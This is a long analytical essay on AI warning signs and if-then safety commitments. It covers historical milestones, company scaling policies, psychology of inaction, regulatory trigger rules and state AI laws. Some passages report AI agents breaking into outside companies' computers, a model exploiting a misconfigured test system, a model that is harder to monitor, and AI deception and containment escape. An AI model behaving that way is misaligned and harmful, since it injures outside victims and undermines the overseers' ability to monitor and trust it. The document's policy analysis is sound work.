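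Harder tests are a sensible response to an alert, since the alert threshold is meant to allow time for a closer look. But once many models have reached that threshold, people learn very little from another alert. Google would need to say how far the models still are from the critical level, or set a new alert closer to it. These cases show that the company reports its early warnings and responds with work that doesn't delay a product, but they show much less about what it would do if reaching a critical level would block an important launch.

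The timing of Google's reports has caused more argument than their conclusions. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document 22 days later. The first version of that document did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers. It had said earlier that the March release was experimental and that it publishes full documentation when a model becomes generally available.

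The Seoul text asks for transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, which gave Google only a weak defence. The company had opened the "experimental" model to free users within days, and they face the same risks whatever the label. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier one. Both companies could have published reports on time without delaying anything, so these lapses are harder to excuse than a failure to pause.

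### Which steps were costly

A step that a company would have taken anyway is no evidence that its commitment had any influence. By Bayes' rule, an action is evidence of influence only if it is more likely with the commitment than without it, and most such actions will be ones the company would prefer to avoid. Publishing a framework, naming a threshold and reporting that a model is below it require very little of a large developer. Filters against bioweapons require more, but few customers want what they block.

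OpenAI's monitoring is a better test. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the work being monitored. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity in September that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Monitoring was therefore using capacity the company could have sold. The limits on Astra's cyber abilities also had drawbacks, some of them for other people. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work on defending computer systems.

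The training pauses probably lost OpenAI more research time than any other step it took, but the two-week pause is weak evidence that the company acted on its framework. Any company whose AI has just broken into another firm's computers has strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and secure its own. The hold on the largest run is better evidence, because OpenAI kept it in place after the pause on other training ended and while it suspected that Astra was Critical. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that the company was moving resources to safety work.

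OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model, within weeks of its planned launch. This was a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still selling, capacity was scarce, and a replacement was ready by mid-November. OpenAI also had a reason to look responsible, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day. Even so, it would have been easier for OpenAI to release the model with a warning and more monitoring, as it had done for the known weaknesses of GPT-6 Astra. The cancellation remains the strongest evidence here that a company will withhold a product because of what its own tests found.

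OpenAI has since asked its competitors to share the burden of holding back. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post that proposes common thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and says its own pauses have hurt it competitively. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to show to pass.

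## What the cases share and where they differ

Most people who have named a warning sign about AI never said what they would do if it appeared. The companies that wrote if-then commitments did, and so did people who made bets. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | Kind of claim | Precision of trigger | Met? | Who judged | Response promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Claim about the task | Fairly precise | Yes, 1997 | Anyone watching | None | Hofstadter openly dropped the sign; Kasparov disputed the result |
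| Go | Forecasts and claims about the task | Precise | Yes, 2016 | Anyone watching | None | A few people worried more; governments spent more on AI |
| Turing test | Forecast, later a claim about intelligence | Loose in 1950, strict in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Short versions yes; two-hour version untested | Interrogators | None, apart from the bet | Few researchers announced a change of mind |
| Benchmarks | Claims about tasks | Exact | Mostly yes | Test makers | None, apart from prizes | Harder tests; the Winograd authors openly dropped theirs |
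| Etzioni's canaries | Promise to act | Vague | One yes, two partly, one no | Nobody in particular | Off-switches and red lines, from an unnamed "we" | Forgotten |
| Bets and forecasts | Forecasts | Mostly exact | Many yes, some open | Agreed judges or the bettors | Payment; from Christiano, also new probabilities | Several losers conceded early; their broader views moved less |
| Anthropic's policy | If-then commitment | Partly defined | Level 3 not ruled out, 2025; AI research threshold met, 2026 | Anthropic | Safeguards and, until February 2026, a pause | Misuse safeguards honoured; security standard loosened; pause pledge openly dropped |
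| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | If-then commitments | Partly defined | Yes at OpenAI; early warnings at Google | The companies | Safeguards; at OpenAI's top level, a halt | Safeguards mostly followed; one trigger disputed; halt partial |

### A named owner mattered more than a precise trigger

Benchmarks have the most exact triggers in the table, but nobody was obliged to act on a high score. Anthropic added safeguards in 2025 without knowing whether its model had crossed the threshold. A precise trigger lets outsiders see that a machine has met it, but action depended more on whether a particular person or company had promised to act than on how precise the trigger was.

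Four of the cases include a promised response, not counting the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, which is still open. In the three where the promise had a named owner, at least part of the response followed. Etzioni's promise had no owner, and people forgot it.

Four cases are very few. If the one failure had occurred at random, it would have been Etzioni's a quarter of the time. Even if owners honour only 37% of such promises, they would keep three out of three about one time in twenty ($0.37^3\approx 0.05$).

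The sample is also far from random, because these cases are famous or well documented. Each row combines many separate claims, so dividing them differently would change the totals. Companies also chose what to promise, and presumably avoided anything they already expected to break. People willing to put their names to a promise may be unusually likely to keep it, in which case making someone responsible for a promise they didn't make would help less than the table suggests.

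### Pride in being human

Larry Tesler thought people redefine intelligence out of pride when machines catch up. Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a similar idea in five studies with 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) traces their interest to AlphaGo's victories, when they noticed conversations kept turning to what AI still couldn't do.

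They listed 20 human traits. Ten were traits people share with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each trait. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

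In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each trait was to being human. The people who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. Later experiments found that the result was not explained by humanlike descriptions of non-human things in general, or by participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Telling people that AI was advancing was enough to produce it.

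Monin calls the effect a "bump". With about 400 people in each group, a difference of only a seventh of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, so the effect can be real but too small to explain much of what people do.

Santoro and Monin also expected people who read about AI to downgrade the traits they share with it, but those people thought logic and language were as essential as the other participants did. The usual complaint about the AI effect is that people stop giving a skill credit once a machine has it, whereas these participants gave more weight to other traits. They could still conclude that machines lack what matters most without taking back anything they had said about logic.

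The studies measured ideas about humanity, not judgements of risk. A person can believe that love is the essence of being human and also think that a clever machine without it is dangerous. The participants also had not named a warning sign beforehand. In their summary for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that the participants took part before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether regular users still feel threatened.

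*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) gives some reason to doubt it. After exposure to language models, participants rated their own minds more highly but thought the same mental abilities were *less* unique to humans. People defending human uniqueness should have rated those abilities as more unique. The two teams asked different questions, since a trait can be essential to people without being unique to them, so both results may be right. But Hofstadter, who took as much pride in the human mind as anyone in this history, also retreated from his position, so pride can't be the whole explanation.

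### Waiting for someone else to move

People may also notice a warning and not act because nobody around them seems worried, like the students in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment who sat with two actors pretending to be unconcerned. Yudkowsky's essay *Bystander Apathy* also describes groups of three real students, in which someone reported the smoke only 38% of the time, compared with 75% for students who were alone.

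The 38% figure is surprising, because three people have three chances to respond. If each had acted as they would alone, the chance that at least one reported the smoke would have been

$$1-(1-0.75)^3\approx 98\%.$$

Three of the eight groups reported the smoke. The other five stayed even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Eight groups is a small sample, but the true reporting rate is very unlikely to be above about 76%, still far below 98%.

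One cause of inaction is that everyone hopes somebody else will take responsibility. Etzioni's "we" makes this easier because it doesn't specify who should act. Another cause is that each person tries to look calm while checking the others' faces, so everyone sees calm people and concludes there is no emergency.

In his 2017 essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers were in the same position and would stay there until the end. He listed three things that leading researchers had said would convince them AGI was near: seeing how to build it with their current tools, finding that their own work no longer felt difficult, and meeting a machine that seemed impressively smart in conversation. He thought all three would come too late, because researchers at the frontier are always working on something difficult, and a machine that could impress them in conversation would already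 be AGI.

Yudkowsky predicted that people would never be able to say AGI was imminent, and act on it, without fear of looking foolish. He seems to have been wrong about what people could say. By 2023 language models could impress experts, though few people called them AGI. Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds about the danger that spring, and talking about it became much safer once they and many other well-known researchers had signed a statement about extinction. But Yudkowsky had allowed that the signs might become blatant enough for people to start talking very soon before the end. He could therefore say that 2023 was soon before the end, and nobody can yet show otherwise.

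His claim that every sign would remain open to argument has held up much better. Within days of the release of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people disagreed about what it meant, and they still haven't agreed on a point at which everyone should act.

Surveys provide some evidence that researchers did hide their worries. The median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys was 5% both in 2016, when few leading researchers were warning publicly about extinction, and in late 2023, after the public mood had changed. So the events of spring 2023 may have changed what researchers were willing to say more than what the typical researcher believed. Hinton and Bengio are exceptions, since both said their estimates had changed a lot.

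The smoke experiment is only a rough guide, though, because the students were deciding within minutes whether to speak up, while AI researchers have had years to argue, publish and answer surveys in private.

*The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a related problem. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When the same alarm later becomes justified, people are used to ignoring it. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The supplement gives several examples of AI deception and similar behaviour and says the world has done nothing in response.

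People who explain away one warning sign may dismiss the next one too, but the break-ins of 2026 are a counterexample. People had explained away o1's use of a misconfigured computer during a test in 2024, yet OpenAI still paused some of its training when its agents broke into Hugging Face two years later. The later incident was much harder to dismiss as a curiosity because it had a victim outside the company.

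### Explaining away a failed forecast

In a 1998 paper, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described experts who claimed to have been almost right. He also measured how far experts change their minds. Before an event, he asked them how likely the event was if their own view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. By Bayes' rule, those answers determine how much an expert should change their mind once the outcome is known. Tetlock called this a reputational bet.

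A summary of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* by the investment-research firm CXO Advisory lists the defences experts used when they lost such bets. They said they had only been wrong about the timing, the event had nearly happened, or they had been unlucky. They had also tended to give probabilities as though their own view were certainly right. Someone that confident should change their mind a great deal after a failed prediction, so the excuses let them avoid a large correction.

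These defences work best for people who predicted something that then failed to happen. Herbert Simon, for example, could overlook a missed deadline and call his forecasts a success. But in most of the later mistakes about AI, a machine did something that people had thought impossible or remote. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, so nobody could plausibly say that it had nearly lost. People who were wrong in this way can more easily say that the feat wasn't the one they meant, or that it doesn't matter. This probably explains why arguments about AI so often turn into arguments about definitions.

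Still, many people in these cases conceded openly. McDermott admitted his error about chess within days, the Winograd authors gave up their own test, and Barnett paid before he had to. These people are probably a favourable sample, because those who write about having been wrong are easier to find than those who say nothing.

They usually conceded only the narrow forecast. Caplan accepted that AI could pass his exams but kept betting against explosive economic growth. He may have been defending his wider view, or the two positions may simply be consistent. Tetlock's method could distinguish these explanations only if Caplan had said beforehand how much an A should change his view of the economy, as Christiano did for his Olympiad bet.

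### The price of responding

People also have a reason to drop a promise when keeping it would hurt them. The best evidence comes from comparing Anthropic's decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The Opus 4 decision led mainly to filters that few customers minded. For Opus 4.6, declaring the threshold met could have led to much heavier duties under the policy then in force, possibly including a pause. Anthropic resolved a similar uncertainty in opposite ways, and chose the less burdensome option when the stakes were higher. But the thresholds covered different dangers, so the evidence about the two models may also have differed.

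How much a company would have to give up is less good at predicting what it actually does. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, although it had not published a pass mark that required it to. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after withdrawing the pledge to pause. Both companies made real sacrifices, but they chose when and on what terms. They seem to avoid being obliged to make large sacrifices.

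The highest thresholds require the most expensive responses and are also the hardest to define. When a company weakens one of these thresholds, an outsider can't easily tell whether it objected to the expense or found the threshold unworkable. Three companies over three years aren't enough to separate these explanations. Cost explains little about when people change their opinions. Hofstadter would have lost no money by changing his mind sooner, yet it took him 26 years after Deep Blue.

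### Learning that the sign was weak

Many of these warnings weren't good, so pride, embarrassment, cost and the wish to defend a belief may not explain why people ignored them. People may instead have looked at how the machine succeeded and learned that the task needed less intelligence than they had supposed.

If people who discounted a sign were only making excuses, those who wanted it to count should have rejected their reasons. In several cases they accepted them. Kurzweil had bet that a machine would pass the Turing test, but he refused to count Eugene Goostman. Yudkowsky agrees that chess was easier than it looked, although he wants people to be more alarmed. The designers of the Winograd schemas also accepted the reasons for discounting their test, which they had an interest in defending. For chess, the schemas and short conversations with chatbots, people therefore discounted the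 sign mostly because they had learned that it was weaker evidence than they had thought.

That explanation doesn't fit Etzioni's list, because he never said that conversation had turned out to be a poor warning sign. It doesn't explain Anthropic's withdrawn pause either, since the company still considers automated AI research dangerous.

Learning should also sometimes show that a sign was *stronger* than people had thought. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion from AlphaGo, because its techniques looked fairly general. Such upgrades are rare in these cases. The Winograd researchers published their explanation of the schemas' weaknesses in 2022, the year the general approach that had defeated the schemas produced ChatGPT. If people downgrade signs much more often than they upgrade them, motive could be the cause, but adverse selection would produce the same imbalance. Feats that machines achieve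 later will be a better test, because adverse selection affects them less.

### Did minds change after ChatGPT?

In *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you*, published four years before his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky (2013) made a forecast that events have since tested. He objected to an argument common among futurists, that after some event W, everyone will see the truth of X, support Y, and agree with them about policy Z. One of his examples was the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who expected demand for a huge research programme once scientists had greatly extended the life of a mouse. Yudkowsky predicted that the result would get a week of media attention and that nobody would think about it afterwards.

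The other example was the belief that people would take AI safety seriously as AI became more sophisticated. Yudkowsky expected the public to see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Deep Blue. He thought a few more relatively young scientists would be convinced. He expected people to worry about unemployment, as they had in 1930, and use the news to argue for policies they already supported. He thought the policies safety researchers wanted would "not even be on the table".

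Readers countered that people believed in aircraft after the Wright brothers flew and in space travel after Sputnik. Yudkowsky allowed that a machine passing a restricted Turing test might cause a big public "brouhaha", but he wasn't sure that any significant version of this would happen before the end of the world.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The following March, the open letter called for a pause in training. It drew over 30,000 signatures, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), and deeply felt criticism from many people working on AI policy, partly because of a conflict between those worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its future dangers. The statement on extinction followed in May. In the autumn, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and the British government held the first international summit on AI safety.

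Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) argued that these events refuted what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. As an example, he quoted Marius Hobbhahn's story about the future, in which an AI-made virus kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills and would be much more frightened by harm from a new and rapidly improving technology. Barnett thought events had strengthened Schubert's point, because governments had reacted while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy.

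He also argued that language models, rather than a campaign by people worried about AI risk, had mainly prompted the reaction. One reader objected that the new policies hadn't "just happened". Both could be right, since ChatGPT would have made it much easier for campaigners who had prepared for years to get a hearing.

Public concern about AI also rose, then leveled off. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. By August 2023 it had reached 52%. In 2025 it was 50%, although AI had become far more capable by then. The question covers lost jobs and privacy as well as catastrophe, so the answers don't measure how many people had begun to fear what Yudkowsky fears.

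Yudkowsky was clearly wrong about how many people would notice and who they would be. Those who changed their minds included two of the most senior scientists in the field, Hinton at 75 and Bengio at 59. The public also saw ChatGPT as different from Deep Blue, perhaps because people could use it themselves and see that everyone else was using it too. Very few people had named a free chatbot in advance as their warning sign, but ChatGPT changed more opinions than any trigger in the table.

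His forecast about policy was more accurate. A pause was under discussion in 2023, but no government imposed one. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Barnett had cited it as a clear sign that society was responding. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, but added rules for general-purpose models before adopting it in 2024. California's governor vetoed a broad safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one the next year. Governments did more than Yudkowsky expected, mostly by requiring companies to test and report, but much less than he thinks the danger requires.

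Barnett hadn't claimed that attention would be enough, and he worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about no rules. He cited a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to get around digital locks even for lawful purposes. He also thought that if AI turned out to be very good at deceiving its testers, evidence of this would accumulate and regulators would adapt. He gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, such as testing them in simulations or examining their internal workings for hidden motives.

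## Designing if-then commitments that are kept

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, worked with METR in 2023 on the idea behind responsible scaling policies. He explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He thought people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it does. People who expect dangerous models soon would expect the agreement to bring strong safeguards soon, while people who never expect them would be agreeing to little more than some testing.

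### Karnofsky's weapons-expert example

Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could stand in for a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer of those want to. A model that could talk a beginner through the work would remove the first obstacle. His commitment has four parts:

1. Name a "tripwire", his word for a capability threshold. Here, the model could advise someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. With its help, that person would have a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
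2. Test for the capability with a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when a model gets near the tripwire and not only once it has clearly crossed it.
3. Require safeguards. People determined to get the advice must reliably fail, and terrorists must be very unlikely to get hold of the model's weights.
4. If the developer can't provide these safeguards, it must not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

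The hardest part is testing whether a model could help beginners make a biological weapon. Ideally, researchers would give one group of beginners a laboratory and the model, give another group only the laboratory, and see which could make the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers could run a similar one with a pathogen that is harmless to people, at considerable expense. They could also have a human expert stand in for the AI over chat, see where beginners get stuck, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. Developers mostly use the cheapest method, asking the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably safe, but a good score does little to show whether it is dangerous, as Anthropic found with Claude.

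Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed preparing "limit evals" for models that do well on the easy tests. A limit eval is the hardest relevant test that people could in principle run within about a year, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a disaster, but nobody would have a practical way to show that. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume the model may well have the dangerous capability, and act on that assumption.

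Karnofsky would use if-then commitments only where safeguards are difficult, because developers should simply adopt the easy ones. The danger must also be large, with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. Such commitments will probably be expensive to keep. He didn't expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he wanted outside auditors and eventually laws to back them up.

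### Why sincere promises come undone

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem now known as *time inconsistency*. The best plan today can stop being the best plan later, even if nothing unexpected happens. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will never build dams there. Once people live there, the government will want to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build the houses.

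A company that promises to pause faces the same problem. Suppose being believed is worth 6 to the company, because good people come to work for it and politicians leave it alone. When the trigger comes, the company would lose 4 by pausing, or 1 from embarrassment by breaking the promise.

| What happens | Benefit of being believed | Later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company promises nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
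| People believe its promise, and it pauses | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| People believe its promise, and it carries on | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Nobody believes its promise, and it carries on | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Beforehand, the company would rather make and keep the promise than promise nothing. But once it has the 6, it does better by carrying on. Outsiders who work this out won't believe the promise, so the company can't get even the 2 it would have been happy with.

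A penalty can solve this. If the penalty for breaking the promise is $F$, and outsiders can prove a breach with probability $d$, the company will pause when

$$6-4>6-1-dF,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad dF>3.$$

A penalty above 3 is enough if outsiders are certain to prove a breach, but it must be above 12 if they can prove only one breach in four. A company that writes an ambiguous trigger and judges its own models keeps the chance of proof, $d$, low, so even a large penalty may not change its behavior.

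Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in 1960 that people can gain by giving up their own freedom to choose. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable. He later described a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address the letter to the medical licensing board. If a random laboratory test found cocaine, the clinic mailed the letter. The patients chose the penalty, but they didn't run the test or hold the letter. Anthropic, however, kept control over whether to carry out its own pledge to pause.

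People can also have a good reason to break a promise, which is that they have learned something new. Time inconsistency means breaking it over costs that everyone could foresee. A well-designed commitment should therefore be easier to change because of a discovery about the danger than because pausing is expensive.

### Failing banks and government deficits

Outside AI, governments have used trigger rules for decades. American bank regulators in the 1980s had wide discretion and often used it to wait. In its 1991 testimony *Bank Supervision*, the GAO, which audits for Congress, judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases, and called for a "tripwire system". Congress passed one that year, called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. As a bank's capital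 falls, regulators must take increasingly severe action, and they normally have 90 days to take over a bank in the lowest category.

Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, so the prompt corrective action rule had no serious test until the financial crisis. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and 2011, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed had cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process.

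The rule may still have helped, because a comparison of failed banks leaves out any that it saved. Regulators told GAO that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. There is stronger evidence that the trigger came too late. Bad loans and poor management usually appear before capital falls, and by the time it falls, a bank may be beyond saving. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. Regulators could have acted during that time, but in many cases they did nothing or waited until the last few days.

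The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, agreed that relying on capital had limited the rule but found that regulators had applied it appropriately. So regulators seem to have done what the rule required but much less of what it only allowed. The problem persisted in March 2023, when Signature Bank collapsed while still classed as well capitalised. The Cato Institute cites GAO's finding that the bank's regulator had lacked urgency even though the bank had repeatedly failed to fix known problems.

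The European Union's deficit rule had a clear trigger but weak enforcement. The 1992 Maastricht Treaty set a limit on government deficits of 3% of national output, and a pact that Germany had pressed for added fines of up to 0.5% of output. In November 2003 Germany and France both exceeded the limit. The European Commission recommended moving them a step closer to sanctions, but the decision belonged to the member states' finance ministers, some of whom could expect to need the same leniency later. The ministers put the procedure on hold.

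In 2011 the EU reversed the default for countries that use the euro, so that a proposed fine takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. Five years later, Spain and Portugal missed their deficit targets, and the Commission recommended a fine of zero. The reform had only moved the discretion from the ministers to the Commission. In the pact's first quarter-century, no government paid a fine for its deficit. Governments also supplied the figures. In 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7%, but the final figure was more than 15%.

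Even so, the limit seems to have affected budgets. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund found in 2018 that it had made large deficits rarer, but also surpluses, and that more countries ended up with deficits near 3%. A widely watched limit can apparently influence behaviour without any fines, though it can also become a target for people who would otherwise have done better.

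AI has no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet, so we can't use these records to predict how well a particular AI rule would work. They do give reasons to choose an indicator that moves early, and to be wary of any step that is optional for regulators.

### How precise, and how early

A precise trigger is easier to enforce, but it can miss the danger or, as with bank capital, catch it late. Making the trigger broader covers more but lets the developer decide what it means. Karnofsky points out that phrases in the early company policies, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", leave a lot of room for interpretation once models can pass easy tests.

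One solution is to set several precise triggers, any one of which is enough to require action. GAO recommended that bank regulators consider adding triggers, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed wanted some change to the rule. But more triggers produce more false alarms. If each of three independent tests wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so in $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%, of cases.

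The trigger must come early enough for the developer to finish its safeguards before the dangerous capability arrives. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, needs four months for a laboratory trial to confirm a worrying result, and then needs six months to build the safeguards. If a model reaches the warning level just after a test, the safeguards will be ready thirteen months later. The warning level should therefore be at least thirteen months of progress below the dangerous capability. The company could use a much smaller margin if it started on the safeguards before the trial ended, but it would sometimes build safeguards that the trial then showed were unnecessary.

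### When the tests are inconclusive

Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 show how much depends on what a company does when it can't tell whether a model is dangerous. Better tests will help, but companies will have to make such decisions before those tests are ready. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score considerably, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

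Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with beginners in a laboratory. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should instead have to provide evidence that their models are safe. Righetti's approach would avoid many unnecessary pauses, but a model could be on sale for months before the trial ended. If regulators took Miotti and Wasil's approach literally, they might never approve any model, since no existing test can prove one safe.

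A commitment can use each approach at a different stage. As long as a model fails the easy tests, the developer needs no further evidence that it is safe. Once the model passes them, the developer must treat it as dangerous until a harder test gives good evidence that it isn't.

Some pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose that a model with the dangerous capability has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and that safeguards would remove almost all of this risk. The safeguards are then worth about $5 billion if the model has the capability and nothing if it doesn't. If waiting for them costs $1 billion, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above about 20%. Just above that threshold, waiting is the right policy even though almost four out of five pauses would be unnecessary. A company should say in advance that it expects unnecessary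 pauses, or people will take the first false alarm as proof that the policy was foolish.

### Who decides

The best-known plan for having an outsider judge whether an AI trigger had been met came from a commercial contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license to it only some "pre-AGI" technology, and not AGI itself. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the two companies' attempts to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but that definition is hard to use in a contract. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI reportedly meant systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was more precise but a poor proxy, since a narrow product that sold well could also earn that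 much.

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that it had reached AGI. Once the panel did, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if they had not already expired in 2030. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, so an outside judge made sense.

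The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. This suited a contract in which OpenAI would gain from a declaration, but it would be the wrong design for a safety commitment, where a company has a reason to keep quiet. Whoever judges such a commitment needs the power to open an inquiry without waiting for the company.

The arrangement seems to have lasted six months. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concludes that the clause is dead. There is no public sign that the panel ever made a ruling, so we don't know how well it would have worked. By the time Greg Brockman made his claim about AGI in September, OpenAI's payments no longer depended on whether he was right. The two companies had agreed to replace the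 arrangement, which is reasonable for a contract that mainly affects them. But if a commitment is meant to protect the public, the people who made it shouldn't be able to remove whoever decides whether its condition has been met.

Independent evaluators may be more practical judges of AI companies than competitors are. Competitors have the skills and a motive to find faults, but mutual testing is hard to arrange. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies drafted contracts to test each other's models before the plan collapsed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In the payoff example, this access would raise $d$, the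 chance of proving a breach, but it would not add a penalty. An evaluator who depends on the company for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### What three state laws add

Three American states have begun to turn companies' promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and decides whether to release a model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

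New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

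These laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its published framework, and the Illinois audits should make breaches easier to find. But companies still choose the thresholds and decide what happens when a model reaches them. None of the three laws sets a capability level at which development must stop.

Companies can also change their frameworks. California requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the company doesn't have to wait before using the new version. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4 and published a justification. The California law was not yet in force, but it would have allowed this change.

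A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. They can put cautious wording in the document the law covers and more ambitious plans elsewhere. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

The fines are small. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that California's main duties cover. The largest developers would lose far more by delaying a product for a week, so if they obey, it will mostly be to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

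### Commitments that nobody made at the time

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short forum post, proposes acting as if people had written if-then commitments years ago. A 2020 commitment, it suggests, would have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or fake good behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. AI has now done these things or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies implement them.

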